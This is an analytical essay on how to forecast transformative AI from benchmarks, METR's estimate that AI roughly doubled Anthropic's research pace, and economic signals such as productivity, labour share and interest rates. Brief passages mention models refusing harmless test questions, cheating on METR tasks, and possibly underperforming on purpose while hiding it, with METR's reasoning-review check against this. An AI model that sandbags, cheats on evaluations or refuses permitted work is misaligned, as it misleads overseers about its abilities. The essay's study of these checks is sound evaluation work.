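The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time. If their errors had been randomly distributed, they would have averaged about 60%. The actual average is higher because the errors cluster. In most of the groups where a good model made any errors, it got only one of the four questions wrong.

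Which figure matters depends on the outcome being forecast. A mathematician who can check a proof needs an AI to find it only once, but a company that wants AI to run its accounts without supervision needs it to be right nearly every time, so a forecaster waiting for the automation of ordinary jobs should choose a sign that requires consistency. The choice also changes the apparent gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the second. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better, because one more point may represent a small gain in ability or an enormous one.

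The exam is weaker evidence of how models compare with people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates don't reflect everyday use. People answered the original question in each group and were right 90.8% of the time. Nobody tested their consistency, but if their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The models' 86%, which may be a poor score for software, may therefore be very good by human standards.

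### Work that has no answer key

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that most benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with easily verified answers. Much research doesn't consist of such tasks, so METR's November 2026 update included a few tasks that call for judgement.

In one of them, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR nevertheless rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar" (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

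Models did worse than people on another task, which was to rate philosophical arguments. The task probably used the set of rated conceptual arguments on which METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 before its release. If so, a model presumably does well by rating arguments much as people did. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

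There is good reason to expect gains on hard-to-check tasks to lag behind gains on checkable ones. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct program at once, whereas the value of a research direction may take years to emerge. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check. Automatic checks can overstate a model's ability even in programming. Commenters on *METR research update algorithmic vs holistic evaluation* took its main lesson to be that this happens often, though they noted that the study was small.

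Other tests of judgement point the same way:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The researchers' own rate of agreement was an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.
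- On an open-ended research task in June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success.

Hall and Myers mention a contrary analysis, in which AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of experts. TASTE counts agreement with researchers as correct, so a model with better taste than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

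The best rating on the evaluation-design task rose from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it, which suggests that judgement is improving alongside checkable skills. But that is one task over one year, and METR has too few such tasks to estimate a rate. At its recent pace, the time horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year, but nobody knows how much improvement in research questions that corresponds to. Forecasters can reasonably expect judgement to follow checkable skills, but the length of the delay is very uncertain.

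### Scores that are too low

Tests can also understate what a model can do. The tester may give it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, a problem known as weak elicitation. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 tries right in 55% of the mathematical and symbolic groups at its low reasoning setting, and in 98% at its high one. Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points overall because it refused some harmless questions. METR also gives a model zero on any task where it cheats, though *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

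A model might also deliberately underperform without disclosing it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes checking GPT-5 for this. With the help of an AI that reviewed the model's reasoning, METR judged that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The reliability of this check depends on how honest the model's written reasoning is, and the check will need repeating for every new model.

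If a test fails to draw out an ability that AI has, failures become less informative, whereas shortcuts make passes less informative. Suppose a test reveals an ability only half the time that AI has it. The chance of a pass then falls from the usual 60% to 30% if the forecast event will happen, and from 20% to 10% if it won't. A pass is as informative as before, because it is still three times as likely in the first case. But a failure now lowers a 10% forecast only to about 8%, instead of 5%. A forecaster may reasonably suspect both problems in the same test, in which case neither result should move the forecast very much.

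### What the remedies can fix

Keeping questions secret is the obvious defence against contamination. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. But secrecy would not have helped with the Winograd schemas, and it is hard to maintain when testing a closed model, because an outsider normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers. Kelly and colleagues also work at Google, which competes with other companies whose models they tested, though two OpenAI models came first, so there is no sign that this helped Google.

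Renewing a test often deals with saturation as well. Sarma and colleagues favour benchmarks that add new questions every month or generate them while the test is running. This works well for short questions but becomes very expensive for long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, doing this for 50 month-long tasks would cost more than five million. METR's new suite avoids much of this expense by estimating most human completion times instead of measuring them, but this makes the horizons less certain at the lengths of most interest. Some models also need to take both the old test and the new one, so that progress can be distinguished from a change in the test.

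Using several measures of one ability helps only if they have different weaknesses. A good set would combine an automatic test, an expert-graded test, and a record of what happens when people give AI real work. Such measures already disagree. Faisal reports that in the company data Naam analysed, AI's time horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes on Google's, far below the hours that benchmarks imply. This disagreement helps a forecaster see which inference to investigate.

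The last remedy is to write down in advance exactly what will count. Etzioni's canaries were not defined this precisely, and people can still argue about three of the four. But precise rules can become outdated. A well-known Metaculus question, written in 2020, asks when an AI will be "weakly general." Its conditions include scoring 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas and passing the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. Anybody can check the first condition, but it has lost most of its meaning. The second is closer to what people care about, but the contest that would have settled it has not been held since 2019. A good rule therefore also specifies who will decide unforeseen cases and when to review whether the sign is still worth keeping.

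### When it is fair to move the goalposts

When AI does something that was supposed to require real intelligence, it is sometimes reasonable to conclude that the task never required it. A 2011 paper said that Winograd schemas required common sense, but it would have been silly to insist that AI had common sense just because it could solve them by 2019. People who expect transformative AI soon often accuse sceptics who draw such conclusions of moving the goalposts, and they are sometimes right.

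A revision to what an indicator means is legitimate if there is evidence for it besides the unwelcome result. After GPT-4 solved ten problems, Horace He tried it on ten newer ones. If it had solved those too, his reason for discounting the first ten would have failed. The revision should also apply only to future readings. The old prediction should stay on the record and be scored as written, because otherwise a forecaster could explain away every mistake.

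Sceptics who raise a requirement and people who lower one should both state the old and new versions. Kokotajlo did this when he cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding. The cut made the target easier to reach, but because he gave both figures, others can reverse it and see how it changed the forecast date.

A good reason to discount a sign doesn't cancel the evidence completely. In the example with the shortcut, the forecast should still rise from 10% to 13%, because even a compromised sign is more likely to appear if transformative AI is coming than if it isn't. A sceptic who explains away ten such signs and never raises their forecast is making a mistake, even if each explanation is plausible, unless all ten signs had the same shortcut.

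METR's evaluation-design task would be a good place to try this. If the question is only whether AI can design evaluations, "borderline above the bar" could support a yes and "not one was useful" a no. A forecaster could instead ask whether, by the end of 2027, METR will use an AI-designed evaluation in a published assessment after its staff have picked it from a mix of human and AI designs without knowing which were which. Sceptics who think this would not show judgement should say now what evidence would.

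## Whether AI is speeding up AI research, and how anyone can tell

AI that helps build better AI could bring the next improvement sooner, and the one after that sooner still. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion." People in the field now call this recursive self-improvement.

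Many forecasters rank AI speeding up AI research as the first sign to watch because it affects how much warning every other sign gives. A sign that would normally appear 24 months before transformative AI would give only 12 months' warning if AI doubled the pace of progress when the sign appeared. If the pace doubled again six months later, the warning would be nine months in total, but a legislature would still need as long as before to pass a law.

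A speed-up in AI research becomes an explosion only if each gain speeds up the next by more than the work gets harder. Otherwise, research could become twice as fast and stay that way for years.

### What researchers expected to see

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 they had invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Field and colleagues found ten through contacts and recommendations and the rest through papers and workshops, many of them on AI that writes code or improves itself, so the sample probably favours people who already took the idea of automating AI research seriously. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the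 most severe and urgent risks from AI, though the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth.

Seventeen participants described roughly the same sequence of milestones. AI first speeds up researchers, who still check its work. It then handles parts of a project while people choose the direction, and finally it runs whole research cycles alone. Four participants would track this progress by time horizon, from the one- or two-hour tasks of 2025 to research projects of 40 hours or more. METR's 27-hour horizon would pass 40 hours in January 2027 if it kept growing at its recent rate, but it is measured on tasks with checkable answers. Another suggested milestone was AI that makes AI researchers ten times more productive.

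Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, this sign will first appear inside those companies, where outsiders can't see it.

### Measures that disagree

By late 2026 there were several measures of how much AI was helping AI research, and they gave very different answers.

| Measure | Reading in 2026 | Main weakness |
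|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% at Anthropic | Includes code of little value |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level at Anthropic | Code can grow faster than research |
| Self-reported uplift | 4 times at Anthropic; 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey | People misjudge their own speed |
| Controlled trial | 1.04 to 1.2 times among open-source developers | Those whom AI helps most may decline to take part |
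| Pace of capability gains | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | AI is not the only possible cause |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. This is a large change in how engineers work but a poor guide to how fast research moves. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that hardly matters.

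In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, explained that if the answer were literally true, losing AI would hurt the company as much as having its technical staff work at a quarter of their speed in everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely.

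In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of a day works much faster, but adds little value if they would otherwise have skipped the chart.

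Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic cited an earlier staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

### What happened when METR ran trials

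In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. Kwa (2026), in an analysis on METR's website, reports that the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. They had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their estimated fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold. This correction is rough and may be too large, since Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff are experienced users.

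METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who were running several AI agents at once. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the measured uplift was 1.04 to 1.2. METR believes this is too low because the developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. It thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

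The most rigorous measure therefore became less reliable just as the effect it was meant to detect probably grew. The refusals are only limited evidence that AI had become more useful, since the first trial showed that people can like a tool that slows them down.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and four hours reading, thinking and talking to colleagues, and that every project needs the two kinds of work in the same proportion. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, what used to be a day's work takes 4 + 4 ÷ 8 = 4.5 hours, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done (8 ÷ 4.5). Even if coding took no time, output would only double.

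This researcher would also write only 1.8 times as much code, because only 1.8 times as many projects would need it, but Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much. Either the extra code can partly replace other work, for example by letting people test many ideas instead of thinking hard about one, or a lot of it contributes nothing to research.

Kwa starts from the more favourable possibility. In his simplest model,

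researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers write eight times as much code and spend half their time coding, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The estimate changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to other things, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast to explain the extra code, and uplift is 2.75. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day coding, so a fivefold increase in coding speed is enough to explain the extra code, and uplift is about 2.9.

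The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Ten developers in METR's first trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and the code they added with AI was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long as the code they added without it. Kwa uses 1.83 as a very rough central estimate. He also describes colleagues generating tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. The last row below adds an invented assumption that half the remaining code is worthless.

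| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Half of what remains is also worthless | 2.2 times | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The last column accounts for a second bottleneck. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, so Greenblatt suggests that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, doubling the pace with no extra compute would require an uplift of about 3.5.

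Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift is about 2.5, although he notes that others at METR disagree. It could be too low, because he assumes AI helps only with code. It is also compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that the overall speedup from AI was "well short of" a doubling. A company's code output can rise eightfold, and a survey there can show a fourfold uplift, while its research moves at well under twice its earlier pace.

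### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Forecasters can measure how fast the models improve instead of asking people how fast they work. Anthropic invited METR to do this using internal data, and METR published the result on 5 November 2026. The account below of METR's method mostly follows Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

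Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
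| The same comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

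METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025, and it calls the 80% figure a guess. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life." According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

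Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at released models could have said that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that claim hard to defend. But these are benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

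### Evidence that the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

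Readers can therefore examine the case for the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80% figure on trust. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There are reasons to trust METR's judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed details that were awkward for itself and Anthropic. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

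Salvaggio points out that the report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. But chief executive Dario Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, so a finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was inconvenient for him. The share sale is a reason to want the redacted evidence published, but it doesn't show which way the estimate might be wrong.

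The finding also matters because Anthropic had made a doubled pace one of its thresholds. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research by less than that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

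A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. So a company that promises to act when its pace doubles should also state the probability of a doubling at which it will act.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Models improve through bigger training runs and better software. If each used to supply half the progress, and training runs kept growing at their old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

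Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter about equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires an uplift of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the required uplift is about ten. Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12.

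On this reading, the tenfold milestone suggested in the 2025 interviews was reached about a year later. Cotra's figure agrees with the staff's own, but this is weak support, given how badly developers judged their speed in METR's trial. Kwa's estimate for the spring was only 2.5-fold. He counted only help with code, and newer models may have increased uplift quickly, but a fourfold rise in a few months would be extraordinary. At least one of the two calculations is probably far off.

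The least certain input may be software's share of past AI progress. In an essay on software as a driver of AI progress, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions can change estimates of the speed of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. If software had supplied 80% of the past pace of AI progress instead of half, it would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace. The required uplift would then be about five instead of nine, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

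### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their figure is consistent with dividing the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes the remaining 2^0.2, or about 1.15. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI does not speed up progress this much until about five months later, so the group considers the world ahead of the scenario on this measure.

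The group's forecasts had moved earlier three times by then.

| Update in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April | AI replaces a company's programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | The same | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November | AI replaces a company's best researchers | All the authors think it will probably happen in 2027 |
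| November | AI beats top experts at virtually every task | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the author |

The last change in Lifland's forecast was larger than the difference between the dates, because the November milestone is harder than the August one. In August he expected AI that could replace programmers to arrive in 2030. In November he thought AI would probably replace the best researchers by the end of 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

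Several calculations supported the new dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can handle gave late 2027, and from staff reports of uplift, mid-2028. The group also took its own model's simulations and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, but it became later when they also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

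These calculations aren't fully independent, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic, and the group names METR's report as its largest source. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as known.

Before the report appeared, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. Suppose an assessment like METR's would produce a figure near 1.7 half the time if the true speed-up were that high, and one time in ten if it were lower. Someone who fully trusted the model would then raise the 4% only to about 17%, and would doubt the measurement. Lifland and colleagues doubted their model instead. That seems reasonable, because the model was built from past trends and the question is whether those trends have broken. There was also another hint of a speed-up, as Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic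 had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Still, a forecaster who gives some weight to the old model's low probability should move less than they did.

### Whether compute deserves some of the credit

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes how much of this was due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses to train its models, but companies also need compute to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce ideas several times as fast, a sensible company will increase its testing compute to match. Greenblatt's formula would then give labour 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

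The change matters a good deal for the 1.7. The same logarithmic rule gives:

| Total speed-up at Anthropic | AI's part if its share is 80% | AI's part if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Several entries in the table would hardly have surprised him.

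Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic could buy more compute without paying more for each extra unit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary, Tadepalli thinks this assumption is probably false. Extra testing compute has to come from new chips or be diverted from training and customers. If it became much more expensive, Anthropic would have added less of it, and AI would deserve more of the credit. He calculates that the price would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of that compute for AI's share to reach 80%. He also finds support in what Anthropic's staff told METR. One said they were held back only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

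The dispute is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then neither part of the speed-up would have happened without AI, and 80% could be a fair answer. The split between the two parts matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will continue, because AI can go on producing ideas, but the compute to test them takes money, chips and electricity. Tadepalli thinks his result favours laws that limit compute for research.

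Money can produce a feedback loop too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that more revenue pays for more compute, which keeps the cycle going. This loop could speed up AI progress even if AI did not help researchers.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models began in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. An invention as significant as reasoning models could double the pace of progress for a year before its effect fades.

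### Whether the loop will keep going

Six weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026) took the sceptic's side in the debate over recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Introducing the essay on his blog, the economist Noah Smith describes a widespread belief in the AI world that AI's abilities will "take off" as it gets better at improving itself. In a later analysis of company data, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the length of task AI could complete in OpenAI's own research grew slowly between June and October, which gives the sceptics some support. However, researchers may hand over harder tasks as AI improves, which would hide some of its progress. The data also come from OpenAI, so Anthropic could have sped up while OpenAI did not.

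Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, accepts that thousands of AI agents now do fairly productive work inside the leading companies, but doubts that their employees' alarm is justified. He thinks the competitive culture around these companies amplifies every worry, and notes that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. His argument weakens the evidence from staff surveys and insiders' forecasts, because people who work in the same culture may make the same mistakes, but it applies less to benchmark scores.

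Weak judgement may limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic itself says that Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals, and that more compute and data may not produce good judgement. But it argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

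Anthropic also offers some evidence that AI models' judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 beat it 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and used another copy of Claude as the judge, the rise between the two models is more informative than the 64%.

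As the earlier calculation with the eight-hour day shows, even a small remainder of human work can limit the uplift from AI. If AI can't help at all with 5% of a researcher's former workload, and every project needs that part, research labour can never become more than 20 times as productive. For a tenfold uplift, that part can be no more than 10%. Companies could check this by recording how their researchers spend their time, which Kwa also wants to improve his estimate. If Anthropic's researchers still spent three hours of every day on work that AI had not sped up, and each project needed as much of it as before, Cotra's tenfold uplift would be impossible.

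METR compared one fast year with the period before it, which can show that the pace rose but gives little evidence of whether it is still rising. If better AI keeps speeding up AI research, Anthropic's pace in 2027 should be well above twice the old one. A pace that stays near double would suggest a single large step, whether from AI, compute or a new technique. AECI may not be able to distinguish these cases for long, because saturated benchmarks will show a slowdown even if research is accelerating.

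## Whether economic signs come early enough

Economic statistics avoid two problems with benchmarks. Developers cannot train a model on future productivity figures, and those figures have no maximum. Official bodies collect the statistics, often under definitions that have changed little for decades. The statistics also measure effects on the world, which most people care about when they ask about transformative AI. But by the time an effect is large enough to appear in national figures, there may be little lead time left.

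### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) considered whether improvements in computing would soon make economic growth accelerate without limit. In his model, this can happen if computers and software easily replace workers, because output then no longer depends on the number of workers and companies can reinvest it in machines that produce still more. He derived six signs that should appear as the singularity approaches and checked each against American data.

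| What should happen beforehand | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Apart from computers, their prices were falling slowly |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | It was shrinking slightly relative to output |
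| Information technology makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over a century |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but his dates of a century or more depend on extending slow trends in a straight line. For example, a share that rose from 5% to 10% in ten years would take another 140 years to reach 80% if it kept adding half a point a year, but only 30 if it kept doubling every decade.

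The wage test also depends on the model. Nordhaus expected wages to rise because each worker would have more machines to work with. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, assumes that machines can do everything workers can, so more machines make labour less scarce and less valuable. Rapidly rising wages would therefore be a sign of the singularity in Nordhaus's model but evidence against it in Korinek's. Both economists expect productivity to accelerate and labour's share of income to fall, so those two series are better indicators.

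### Productivity and labour's share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years, so Nordhaus's first test is still negative.

The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, but Axios reported that an upward revision to this figure reflected investment in the AI build-out as well as consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction whether or not anyone later uses it productively, so fast growth of this kind is more a measure of investment in AI than of AI's effects on the economy.

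AI could be raising productivity at many firms even while national productivity growth looks ordinary. The French central bank surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026, and Genre and Parpais (2026) report that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Of these users, 31% said they had already seen productivity gains, which is about 21% of all firms that size. If those firms were of average size and had become 5% more productive over three years (the survey gives no such figure), national productivity would have risen by about 1%, or a third of a point a year. Ordinary fluctuations would hide a change that small. The surveyed firms expect greater gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment, but companies' expectations for new technology are weak evidence.

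Labour's share has moved in the direction Nordhaus and Korinek would expect. International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the fall may have other causes. The share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and large companies' growing market power. Profits also tend to rise in a boom. Gross income includes depreciation, so a country that buys more short-lived chips will show a lower labour share even if no machine replaces a worker. A record low is therefore weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger if the fall sped up and was largest in the industries that use AI most.

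### Korinek's four groups of signs

Korinek recommends monitoring four kinds of evidence about artificial general intelligence, only two of which are economic:

- **Research breakthroughs**, especially any that automate research itself.
- **Product releases**, judged by benchmarks and by using the products. Korinek thinks there is no good substitute for trying them in one's own work.
- **Deployment across the economy**, to see which tasks AI can and can't do in real workplaces.
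- **Financial markets**, including investment in AI, the share prices of companies that would benefit, and interest rates.

AI deployment in a single workplace can be misleading. Korinek observes that younger economists have adopted AI much faster than older ones, and he often learns what it can do by watching them use it. Financial markets reflect expectations, so they could move years before the expected changes happen, but they are noisy and prone to booms and busts.

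A rising share price for an AI company is hard to interpret because the company might just be taking business from its rivals. Interest rates are more informative because they affect everyone who borrows or lends.

### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, should be high if markets expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for the future. In either case, lenders demand a higher rate.

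Economists often write the relationship as

real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × expected growth in consumption

where *θ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, *θ* of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. Now suppose everyone is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 15 years and that consumption will then grow by 30% a year. Average growth over 30 years is 16%, so the 30-year rate should be 17%.

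In a January 2023 essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

The result looks quite different if investors are unsure. A lender sets the price of a 30-year loan by averaging over possible futures what the repayment will be worth. In the future with explosive growth it will be worth almost nothing, since the lender will be rich already. The other futures therefore determine most of the price:

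| Chance that AI brings explosive growth in 15 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 17% |

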